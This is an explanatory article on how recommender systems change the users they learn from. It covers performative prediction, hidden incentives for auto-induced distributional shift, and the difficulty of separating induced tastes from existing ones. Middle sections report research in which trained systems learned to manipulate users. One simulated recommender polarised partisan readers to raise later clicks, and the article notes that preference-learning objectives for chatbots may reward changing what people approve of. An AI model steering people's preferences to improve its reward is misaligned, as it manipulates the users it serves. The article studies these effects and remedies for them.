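When the fraction is below 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. If people are too sensitive to the predictions, each retraining may leave the outcome further from the new prediction. Suppose the model is trained with squared error, and the outcome is always $1 + 1.2\,\theta$ when it predicts $\theta$. The sensitivity is 1.2, above the limit of 1 on $\varepsilon$, and successive predictions are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without bound.

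Without strong convexity, even a very weak response can prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$. The best choice of $\theta$ is −1 when $y$ is positive and 1 when $y$ is negative. Unless $\theta$ starts at exactly zero, retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can also move the best model a long way, so low sensitivity doesn't guarantee convergence.

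Working recommenders are far from meeting these conditions. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any condition fails. It may still converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the framework so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits recommenders better, since users respond to what they are shown. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. This method was also faster in the paper's benchmark experiments.

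The basic theorem also assumes that the platform sees the whole distribution, which would take unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, but the number of samples it requires grows very quickly with the number of dimensions in the data. With ten dimensions, it requires about a thousand times as many samples per round to get twice as close to the stable model. This requirement covers the worst case, and far less data may be enough in practice.

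Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study platforms that train a model on some people and then apply it to everyone. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They illustrate their results with German employment records, where a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment can get someone a place on a training course. The more people the employment agency sends on courses, the weaker the guarantee about how well its model will work for everyone else. They call this a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

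According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, releasing a new model after every small update works well if people respond weakly to the model, but it is better to collect more data between releases if they respond strongly. Yandex Music's speaker recommender, which gets new weights every ten minutes, is much closer to the first approach.

### People with memories

So far, the same model always produces the same data. That is unrealistic for tastes, because someone's reaction to a cooking video today depends on what they watched last year. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a *transition map*,

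$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t),$$

in which today's data depend on both yesterday's data and the current model. They assume that $\mathrm{Tr}$ responds to a change in either one by at most a factor $\varepsilon$. They prove that retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

With $\beta = \gamma$, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to one half.

The limit falls because effects accumulate. If a platform never changed its model, the direct effect $\varepsilon$ would carry over into the next round as $\varepsilon^2$, then $\varepsilon^3$ and so on. These effects add up to a long-run response of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The new condition replaces $\varepsilon$ in the old one with this long-run response.

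Brown and colleagues use the outcome $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the previous outcome, to show that the stricter limit is necessary. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, retraining produces the same runaway sequence as before: 1, 2.2, 3.64. If the platform had kept the first model, the outcome would have settled at 4. Repeated retraining can therefore keep people's behaviour from settling, even when it would settle under any fixed model.

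Memory can also slow an effect without changing its final size. Suppose users' click rate in the cooking example moves only a tenth of the way towards its new level each round. Retraining still converges to $\theta \approx 0.267$, but each round removes only 7.5% of the remaining distance, so half of it is left after nine rounds. An experiment that ended after two or three rounds would miss most of the effect.

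Brown and colleagues simulated loan applications in which three groups responded to the lender's model with different delays. Each group began as a copy of the same 18,357 people. The group that responded fastest received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, before the difference disappeared. Unless people responded very strongly, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a feedback loop has settled.

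Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify a fixed transition map in practice, let alone measure its sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which uses music platforms as an example, drops the fixed map and lets the data depend in any way on every model the platform has used. It also replaces the single stable model with a stable sequence of models, meaning that no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

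### Learning and steering

The stable model in the cooking example is correct about everyone, but another model has a lower loss. The performative risk is $0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.4$.

| Model | Predicted click rate for $x=1$ | Actual click rate for $x=1$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, $\theta = 0$ | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Stable, $\theta \approx 0.267$ | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
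| Optimal, $\theta = 0.4$ | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model is wrong by 10 percentage points, but it has a lower loss because its exaggerated predictions push people towards more predictable behaviour. A click that happens 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 76.7% of the time, which reduces the loss by 0.019, while the prediction error adds only 0.010.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to reduce loss. If $\phi$ is the current model and $\theta$ its replacement, then

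$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

A platform can reduce its model's loss by *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are now, or by *steering*, which means changing the data so that they are easier to fit. If the platform replaced the stable model with the optimal one, loss on the current data would rise by 0.018, but the resulting change in the data would lower it by 0.027, so the net improvement of 0.009 would come entirely from steering.

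Ordinary retraining would not keep the optimal model. Under that model, people click 80% of the time, so retraining on the resulting data would give $\theta = 0.3$, and later models would return to 0.267. To settle at the optimum, a platform would need a method that accounts for how its models affect people.

A recommender might not gain much by changing its users. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the example, this bound is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.133. The bound shrinks as people respond less to the model.

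The example also rewards predictability rather than engagement. Users with $x = -1$ click 23.3% of the time under the stable model and 20% under the optimal one, but the average click rate across all users is 50% under both. A platform that earned money from clicks would therefore have no reason to prefer the optimal model. It might also steer users, but in a different direction.

### When does training reward steering?

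*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) says that a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if it would improve the system's measured performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it. A recommender that learns only from the next click may have an incentive to change its users, since this would make later clicks easier to predict. But nothing in its training would connect those later clicks to what it shows now.

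They built two small tests of whether a training method keeps such an incentive hidden. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. In the other test, a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
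|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward, but a system that always cooperates gets more reward over time. Krueger and colleagues set the systems to maximise only immediate reward, so a system that cooperates fails the test.

Plain training methods almost always passed the test, but many systems failed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A copy that had given up some reward earlier could be performing well by the time the copies were compared, and so survive. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons led to more failures.

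Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from the average reward that followed it, also failed in three runs out of five. It did so without any such selection, and even though the system was set to ignore the future. The system usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation mostly came after cooperation and earned 0, while defection mostly came after defection and earned −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look at least as good as defecting, and in the failed runs the system cooperated 80–90% of the time.

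Platforms may select models in a similar way without intending to. A company might train each ranker to predict only the next click, but keep the one with the highest user retention after a three-month A/B test. That choice could favour rankers that change users in profitable ways. The comparison with population-based training is only an analogy, though, and a company chooses among far fewer candidates.

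Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its users become more interested in any topic it shows them, and more loyal if they like what they see. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

The paper proposes a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it rarely benefits from its own changes. This greatly reduced failures in the two small tests but did not work well for the news recommender.

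### A recommender that plans ahead

Reinforcement learning can reward steering users much more directly, because it trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and the reward. *User tampering* is possible if the system can increase its reward through this path. The system exploits this possibility if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

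In one simulation, a Q-learning system makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each time a user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 75%.

With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It spent most of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The system also used this strategy on partisan users who had not been in its training, but not on centrists, whom it could not polarise.

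In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has had the highest click rate. The simulation therefore shows that a system can learn to manipulate people even when it gains little by doing so.

The result also depends on assuming that opposing articles make people more partisan. Dean and Morgenstern's rule, under which people turn away from what they dislike, would have a similar effect. If people came to like the other side through mere exposure, showing them its articles would lose clicks later.

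### Taking the incentive away

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose still rewarding the system for clicks, but calculating those clicks as if the user's tastes had developed in some default way that doesn't depend on what the system showed. The system then can't raise its score by changing the user's tastes.

In the first demonstration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10 points. An agent with the new objective takes the long way and earns 1, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short route, because it ignores only the benefits it would cause by pushing.

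They then applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' news recommender. They tried three defaults: tastes that stay fixed, tastes that develop as they would under random recommendations, and tastes that shift slightly further towards each user's favourite topic. All three slowed the drift in users' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more computing time. But interests still drifted, as they did even under entirely random recommendations, because simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see.

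The method also requires the designer to know how tastes would have developed by default. The designer can calculate this in a simulation, but Farquhar and colleagues note that, for real people, even experiments cannot identify the required effects beyond a single step without further assumptions.

### Changing users without an incentive

Systems that don't plan ahead also change people, so removing the incentive to change them has a limited effect. In the cooking example, retraining doesn't plan ahead, but it still moves the click rate of users with $x = 1$ from 70% to 76.7%. The optimal model, which exploits its own influence, moves it to 80%. Two thirds of the larger shift therefore happens without any attempt to cause it. If people were less responsive, with 0.05 instead of 0.25, the proportion would be about 95%. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a recommender that always showed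 users their current favourites didn't plan ahead either, and users' interests still became extreme.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make this objection to proposals like Farquhar and colleagues' in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, a short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes towards the same point as one trained to plan ahead, though to a lesser degree. An incentive to change users seems to make the change larger and can make it deliberate, as with the partisan news readers. But a platform that wants to know how much it changes people has to measure the change, whatever its system's incentives are.

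Users may welcome some of the changes in their tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that both approaches ignore what people want their own tastes to become. Someone who hopes to learn to enjoy opera would welcome a recommender that helped. Carroll and colleagues use tastes under random recommendations as a stand-in for natural development, but those tastes would be a poor standard for judging the change this person wants.

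Chatbots that learn from users' ratings raise the same problem, since a system could improve its ratings by changing what people approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines such an incentive as present when every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. It argues that some existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences implicitly optimise objectives that may lead to undesirable influence. This is a theoretical result about the objectives and does not show that any particular chatbot has learned to influence people.

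### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Several platforms now run recommenders that optimise beyond the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) reports an A/B test on a video platform with 40 million users, comparing reinforcement learning with a policy that optimises only the next step. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos people watched by 8.85% and the number they watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The system optimises satisfaction within a single session, so its objective directly rewards keeping someone watching for the next few minutes but gives little reward for creating a taste that would increase viewing next month.

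Other systems have longer horizons. The recommender in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) optimises the long-term relationship between viewers and video creators. On the live-streaming app Kwai, it raised revenue by 38.64% in a test that gave it to more than 20 million users. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where a fifth of users received it in late 2024, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper describes even a gain of that size as highly significant for an app as large as Kuaishou.

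Pinterest ranks some content partly by whether people will come back to it. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) found that clicks on previously saved items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The increase was larger over seven days than on the same day. The paper attributes this to an effect that builds up over time, but the ranker might also have become better at finding things people would need later in the week. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest combines several such signals, on the grounds that no single one fully captures long-term value to users.

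These experiments show that long-horizon training can change what large numbers of real people do. They cannot show whether the recommenders found existing tastes or created new ones, because either would increase watch time, return visits and retention. After the test, researchers could show both groups the same items for several weeks. If the treated users still chose differently, that would be evidence that the recommender had changed them. To attribute the change to the long horizon, researchers would also need to show that a short-horizon ranker changed its users less.

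## Why can the same clicks come from old tastes or from new ones?

A run of similar choices can come from a growing taste or a fixed one, so someone's full sequence of choices may not show whether a taste is old or new, though it ought to be more informative than total watch time. In some cases, the two explanations fit every possible log equally well, so adding users or collecting longer logs would not help tell them apart.

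### An urn and a population that never changes

An urn holds one ball marked A and one marked B. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same kind, and repeats. The mathematician George Pólya studied this process in the 1920s. It can model a user who chooses between videos A and B, and whose taste for a video grows each time they choose it. Both videos are always offered, so the data loop is not involved.

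Now suppose that users' tastes never change. Each user chooses A with a fixed probability $p$, and the values of $p$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population.

Suppose a log reads A, A, B. The urn produces this sequence with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, because after two draws of A it holds three A balls and one B. A user with fixed taste $p$ produces it with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and the average over the population is

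$$\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}.$$

Every other sequence agrees as well. If a log has $k$ choices of A among $n$, the urn holds 1, 2, …, $k$ A balls at the successive draws of A, and 1, 2, …, $n-k$ B balls at the successive draws of B. The total number of balls goes from 2 up to $n+1$. The probability is therefore

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp,$$

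whatever the order of the choices.

In the urn, every choice changes the user's taste, while in the fixed population nobody's taste ever changes. Yet we couldn't tell the two apart even with a billion logs from each. An effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Here the effect of a choice on later taste is not identifiable. This problem is worse than the one in the earlier example of two users with matching logs, because there a platform with enough users of each type could compare click rates the first time A appeared.

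The two explanations also give the same prediction for the next click. After $k$ choices of A among $n$, the probability of another A is $(k+1)/(n+2)$ under both, which is 75% for someone who has chosen A eight times out of ten. If tastes are fixed, those eight choices are evidence of what the user liked all along, whereas in the urn model they partly caused the user to like A.

The match also doesn't depend on starting with one ball of each kind. Other starting numbers match populations with other spreads of fixed tastes. More generally, a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that a population with fixed tastes could have produced any endless sequence of choices whose probability doesn't depend on their order.

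Matrix factorisation and some other algorithms treat every log as if it came from users whose tastes don't change. Lankireddy and colleagues include contextual bandits in this group, although bandits learn from feedback after every recommendation.

### What a forced choice adds

An experiment can separate the two explanations. Suppose the platform removes B for the first round, so that everyone has to watch A, and then brings B back. Suppose also that having to watch A strengthens a taste for it as much as freely choosing it would.

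| Probability that the next choice is A | Urn | Fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| After the user freely chose A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After the platform forced A | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A user's free choice of A is evidence about their taste, but the platform learns nothing about a user's fixed taste by forcing A on them. After a forced choice, the average chance of choosing A therefore stays at one half unless watching A has changed something. With a hundred users, the platform would expect about 67 choices of A after free choices and 50 after forced ones if watching had no effect, a gap of more than three standard errors.

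The experiment assumes that a forced viewing affects tastes in the same way as a chosen one. If people grow to like a video only when they picked it themselves, the forced group would choose A half the time even though their free choices do shape their tastes. A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a null one.

*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies interventions on sequences of this kind. In its version of the urn, an experimenter draws one ball from each of two compartments, and someone swaps the left-hand ball for a white one. Unaware of the swap, the experimenter adds another white ball to the left compartment, which changes the odds of later draws from it. But the paper's general formula treats the hidden proportions as fixed, so it leaves those odds unchanged. The formula would be right for a population with fixed tastes but wrong for the urn as the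 paper describes it, although the two produce identical sequences when nobody interferes.

### Accidents and jobs

Statisticians met this problem in accident records. Some workers have many more accidents than others, perhaps because they were always more accident-prone or because one accident makes the next more likely. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller called the first explanation apparent contagion and the second true contagion, and showed that both can produce the same distribution of accident counts. He offered no way to tell them apart from the counts alone.

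In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), the economist James Heckman credits Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman with a partial solution in 1951, which used each person's history of events instead of a total count. Histories help if the two outcomes reinforce behaviour unequally. Suppose the urn gains another A ball after a draw of A but gains nothing after a draw of B. The sequence A, B then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while B, A has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Fixed tastes would make the two orders equally likely, so a large enough set of logs would distinguish them from this kind of reinforcement.

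This solution assumes that nothing else changes over time. If A became more fashionable, B followed by A would also become the more common order, even if people's own choices had no effect.

Heckman's terms for the two explanations are now standard in economics. *State dependence* is an effect of past experience on present choice. *Heterogeneity* is variation between people that the researcher hasn't measured, and if it lasts, it can look like state dependence. The difference matters for policy. If being unemployed makes people more likely to be unemployed later, a temporary job-creation programme could have lasting benefits. If some people are just more prone to unemployment, the benefits would end with the programme. Similarly, if a platform tries a new ranker for three months and then withdraws it, the effect on clicks could last if the ranker changed users' tastes, but would end with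 the trial if it only served tastes they already had.

Heckman studied married women's employment in the United States. Among women aged 45 to 59, 91% of those who had worked in both 1968 and 1969 also worked in 1970, compared with 5% of those who had worked in neither year. Either explanation could produce a gap like that. In simplified form, his model says that woman $i$ works in year $t$ if

$$Z_{it}\beta + \delta \sum_{t'<t} d_{it'} + \varepsilon_{it} > 0.$$

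Here $Z_{it}$ contains measured circumstances such as education, children and family income, $d_{it'}$ is 1 if she worked in the earlier year $t'$, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything unmeasured, and $\delta$ is state dependence.

To estimate state dependence, Heckman had to assume that the unmeasured influences followed a normal distribution and were independent of the measured circumstances. He also had to predict how much each woman had worked before the study began, because her unmeasured traits had affected that work too. He found state dependence among the older women but much less among women aged 30 to 44. Methods that controlled poorly for heterogeneity greatly exaggerated state dependence.

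The younger women's records also show how little the order of events can prove. Between 1968 and 1970, 49 of them worked in exactly two of the three years: 24 in the first two, 20 in the last two, and only 5 in the first and third. Both Pólya's urn and fixed tastes would make the three patterns equally common, so neither fits. Heckman concluded that the unmeasured influences on the women drifted, so that neighbouring years resembled each other. He pictured this as an urn in which someone keeps replacing random balls, whatever the last draw was. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that working made these women keener to work. Viewers' interests may drift in the same way, for example when they have a baby or during a World Cup.

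### Friends who were already alike

Friends resemble each other, either because they influence each other (*contagion*) or because similar people become friends (*homophily*). Recommenders that show people what similar users liked raise the same kind of problem. If two users watch more and more of the same things, the recommender may have made them alike, or it may have grouped them because they were already alike.

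Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Joey and Ian. Joey jumps off a bridge, and then Ian does. Ian may have copied Joey, but they may also have met through a love of roller coasters, which came from the same thrill-seeking streak that made both of them jump. If nobody has measured thrill-seeking, observation cannot separate these explanations without further assumptions. The connection runs along the path

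$$Y_J \leftarrow X_J \rightarrow A \leftarrow X_I \rightarrow Y_I,$$

where $Y_J$ is Joey's jump, $Y_I$ is Ian's later jump, $X_J$ and $X_I$ are their hidden traits and $A$ is their friendship. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey is a thrill-seeker. Since they are friends, it is also evidence that Ian is one, and so it helps to predict Ian's jump even if Joey has no influence at all.

Shalizi and Thomas describe two main ways around this problem. Researchers can measure either the traits that drive people's behaviour or the traits that drive their choice of friends. They can also make strong assumptions about the mathematical form of each relationship, but Shalizi and Thomas had found none that were enough by themselves. For example, it isn't enough to assume that every relationship is linear with independent random noise. The 2017 review *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational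 data* describes measuring everything relevant as generally impossible without extremely rich data and close control over how researchers collect them. It adds that friends often share surroundings, which can change both of them at once. Two friends might both start playing a song because they heard it on the radio.

One well-known argument for contagion relied on one-sided friendships, in which one person names another as a friend but isn't named back. If influence is real, the person named should affect the person who named them more than the other way around. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other. The person named still appeared to have more influence in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

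They also show the opposite mistake, where contagion looks like a lasting taste. In another simulation, people of two types first chose by coin toss, then almost always copied a random friend. Most friendships were within a type, so after a while a person's type predicted their choice, even though type had no effect on preferences. The association could reverse within a single run. So if young men on a platform watch a lot of one genre, this is weak evidence that they arrived with a taste for it.

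A recommender's ranker brings people and videos together based on signs that they match, much as friendships form between people who are alike. Unlike someone studying friendships, a platform can record exactly what information led to each recommendation.

### Clicks that people regret

The urn and the fixed population both treat a choice as a sign of what someone likes at that moment. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) doubt that choices always show this. They describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will take it away, and a kind host who, judging by the guest's behaviour, refills it.

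In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control of the user, and only system 2's wishes count as the user's actual preferences. After each item, system 1 pulls the user on to the next with probability $a$. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 has had enough after any given item with probability $1-q$. Until then, items are worth $v$ on average, and afterwards they are worth nothing. The time spent on each item costs 1 throughout, because the user could have done something else with it. These assumptions give

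$$\text{average session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{a}{1-a}, \qquad \text{average net value} = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

In the formula for length, $1/(1-q)$ is the number of items the user wants, and $a/(1-a)$ is the number they watch after they have had enough.

Suppose two users with $v = 3$ both average 14 items per session. The first has $q = 0.9$ and $a = 0.8$, and watches an average of 10 wanted items and 4 unwanted ones, for a net value of 16. The second has $q = 0.8$ and $a = 0.9$, and watches an average of 5 wanted items and 9 unwanted ones, for a net value of 1. Swapping $q$ and $a$ leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so a platform that observes only session lengths could never tell these users apart.

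The second user is also close to quitting. If a new ranker raised $a$ from 0.9 to 0.92, sessions would grow to 16.5 items, but their net value would fall to −1.5. System 2, which decides whether to open the app, would then stop opening it. If a platform raised $a$ gradually, this user's engagement would climb until they suddenly left.

Inferring preferences from clicks therefore requires a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour. Carroll and colleagues consider it almost necessary to know the choice model. Theirs assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose items they value more. In their simulations, they could usually detect a wrong choice model because it predicted choices less well. That check would not help with the two users above, because the right and wrong explanations predict exactly the same session lengths.

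### Changed compared with what?

Even a platform that could read its users' tastes directly would need a baseline to decide which changes it had induced. Carroll and colleagues' simulation shows how much depends on that choice. For the short-sighted recommender and the one that planned ahead, they added up the value of the items that users chose, as judged by different versions of the users' tastes:

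| Tastes used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time, under that recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The recommender that planned ahead does better by the tastes that it helped to produce, and worse by either of the others.

Users' initial tastes are the simplest baseline, but using them means attributing every later change to the recommender, including changes that come with growing up. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of at the start and keeps acting on it. If the patient begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot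 may encourage those patterns, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them. Earlier rankers on an established platform may also have shaped users' tastes before the log begins, so the first tastes it records may not be the initial ones.

Another option, used in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, is to ask how tastes would have developed if the system had done nothing. This accounts for the fact that tastes change anyway, but it is hard to say what doing nothing means for a feed. Without the feed, people might read a book, ask their friends or open a rival app with its own ranker, and each would affect their tastes differently. The paper mainly objects to using this baseline as a goal, because people's natural development isn't always good for them, and a system that evaluated its actions only by the tastes they would have had anyway would not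 be aiming to help them develop better ones.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could take in everything on offer and fully control how their own tastes developed. They use random recommendations instead, which at least removes the ranker's judgement about what to show. Platforms can run this comparison, but random recommendations aren't neutral. They reflect the catalogue, so if four fifths of the videos are about sport, people will see mostly sport. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations also moved tastes, in the opposite direction from both trained recommenders. Part of the gap between a trained recommender and this baseline therefore comes from the baseline's own effect on users.

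## What can separate old tastes from new ones without a new experiment?

Pólya's urn shows that a growing taste and a fixed one can fit the same click logs equally well, so a method that separates the two has to add something to the logs. Researchers working with existing data have added estimates of how likely each exposure was, models of the recommender or the user, accidents that changed what people saw, and people's own accounts of what they like. Several of these methods address a related question instead, such as what people like now or what they would have clicked on anyway, and their results are easy to misread as evidence about where tastes came from.

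### Giving rare reactions more weight

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, and borrow a correction from medical statistics. Let $p_{ui}$ be the probability that the log $D$ contains user $u$'s reaction to item $i$, known as its *propensity*. They estimate a model's average error over all users and items as

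$$\hat L_{\text{IPS}}(f) = \frac{1}{|U||I|} \sum_{(u,i)\in D} \frac{\delta(f(u,i),\, r_{ui})}{p_{ui}}.$$

A reaction that had a 1 in 20 chance of entering the log, a propensity of 0.05, counts 20 times. With this weighting, each user-item pair counts exactly once on average across possible logs, so the estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and none is zero.

Suppose there are 200 user-film pairs, and the user would give the film five stars in half of them and one star in the other half. People mostly watch what they expect to like, so the log contains 50 of the 100 five-star ratings but only 5 of the 100 one-star ratings. One model predicts five stars for every pair. Another predicts four stars for the five-star pairs and one star for the rest.

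| Model | Average error in the log | Weighted error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five stars | 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Four stars or one | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model that has learned nothing about people's tastes scores better on the unweighted log. Weighting ranks the two models correctly, but the result depends heavily on those five one-star ratings. If the log had included only three of them, the first model's weighted error would have been 1.2.

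Schnabel and colleagues found the same reversal with film ratings. They had filled in the missing ratings, so they could calculate each model's true error. Two models had true errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse model look better. The weighted estimates, on average, matched the true errors to three decimal places.

When users choose what to rate, researchers have to estimate the propensities. A Yahoo music dataset makes this easier, because 5,400 of its listeners also rated ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of those ratings to estimate how much more likely people are to rate songs they like. They then trained a model on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had picked themselves, and tested it on the remaining random ratings. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. For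 a mock online shop where 290 people looked for a coat, the researchers estimated the propensities from characteristics of the customers and the coats, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. A small random sample may therefore make weighting much more effective, although the two datasets differ in other ways too.

Some platforms have collected random exposures during ordinary use. KuaiRand, a public dataset from 2022, comes from the short-video app Kuaishou, which inserted random videos into people's normal feeds. The ranker's predictions did not affect who saw those videos.

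Later methods extend the correction. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) applies the same formula to selection that depends on several factors at once. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) adjusts for the recommender's past predictions, which influenced what people saw.

All of this addresses the data loop. In the formula, each user has one true reaction $r_{ui}$ to each item, regardless of what the platform has shown them before. Suppose 40 of the 100 five-star ratings in the example would have been three-star ratings if the platform hadn't spent years recommending similar films. The true average rating is now 3.0, but without those recommendations it would have been 2.6. Weighting recovers the 3.0 correctly but gives no information about the 2.6.

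Researchers could in principle learn more from random exposures by comparing the later choices of users who happened to get many random cooking videos with those of users who got none. This would work much like the forced choice that separates the urn from fixed tastes. But a few random videos among hundreds of personalised ones would probably change tastes too little to measure.

### Subtracting the recommender

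Weighting corrects for ratings that are missing from the data. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to remove the recommender's influence from the ratings that are there, using a single table of users and items with no dates. They model the observed table as

$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + H \odot (R_{\text{obs}}\, S).$$

Here $S$ records how similar items are to each other, so $R_{\text{obs}}S$ is what a recommender would predict from each user's ratings of similar items. $H$ marks the recommendations that users followed and agreed with, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.

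Sinha and colleagues describe $H$ as unknowable without interviewing people, so they replace it with a single number, $\alpha$, for everyone. They also assume that the recommender barely changes users' average ratings or the overall size of each item's ratings, and that its influence shrinks with each pass through the loop. After some rescaling, these assumptions lead to

$$\hat R_{\text{obs}} = \hat R_{\text{true}}\left(I - \alpha\, \hat R_{\text{true}}^\top \hat R_{\text{true}}\right)^{-1}.$$

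A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, breaks a table of ratings into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like thrillers and crime dramas, and gives each pattern a strength $\sigma$. In this model, the recommender leaves the patterns alone and changes only their strengths:

$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a weak pattern of strength 0.2 grows to 0.21, but a strong one of 0.8 grows to 2.22. The method inverts this equation to recover the original 0.8 from 2.22.

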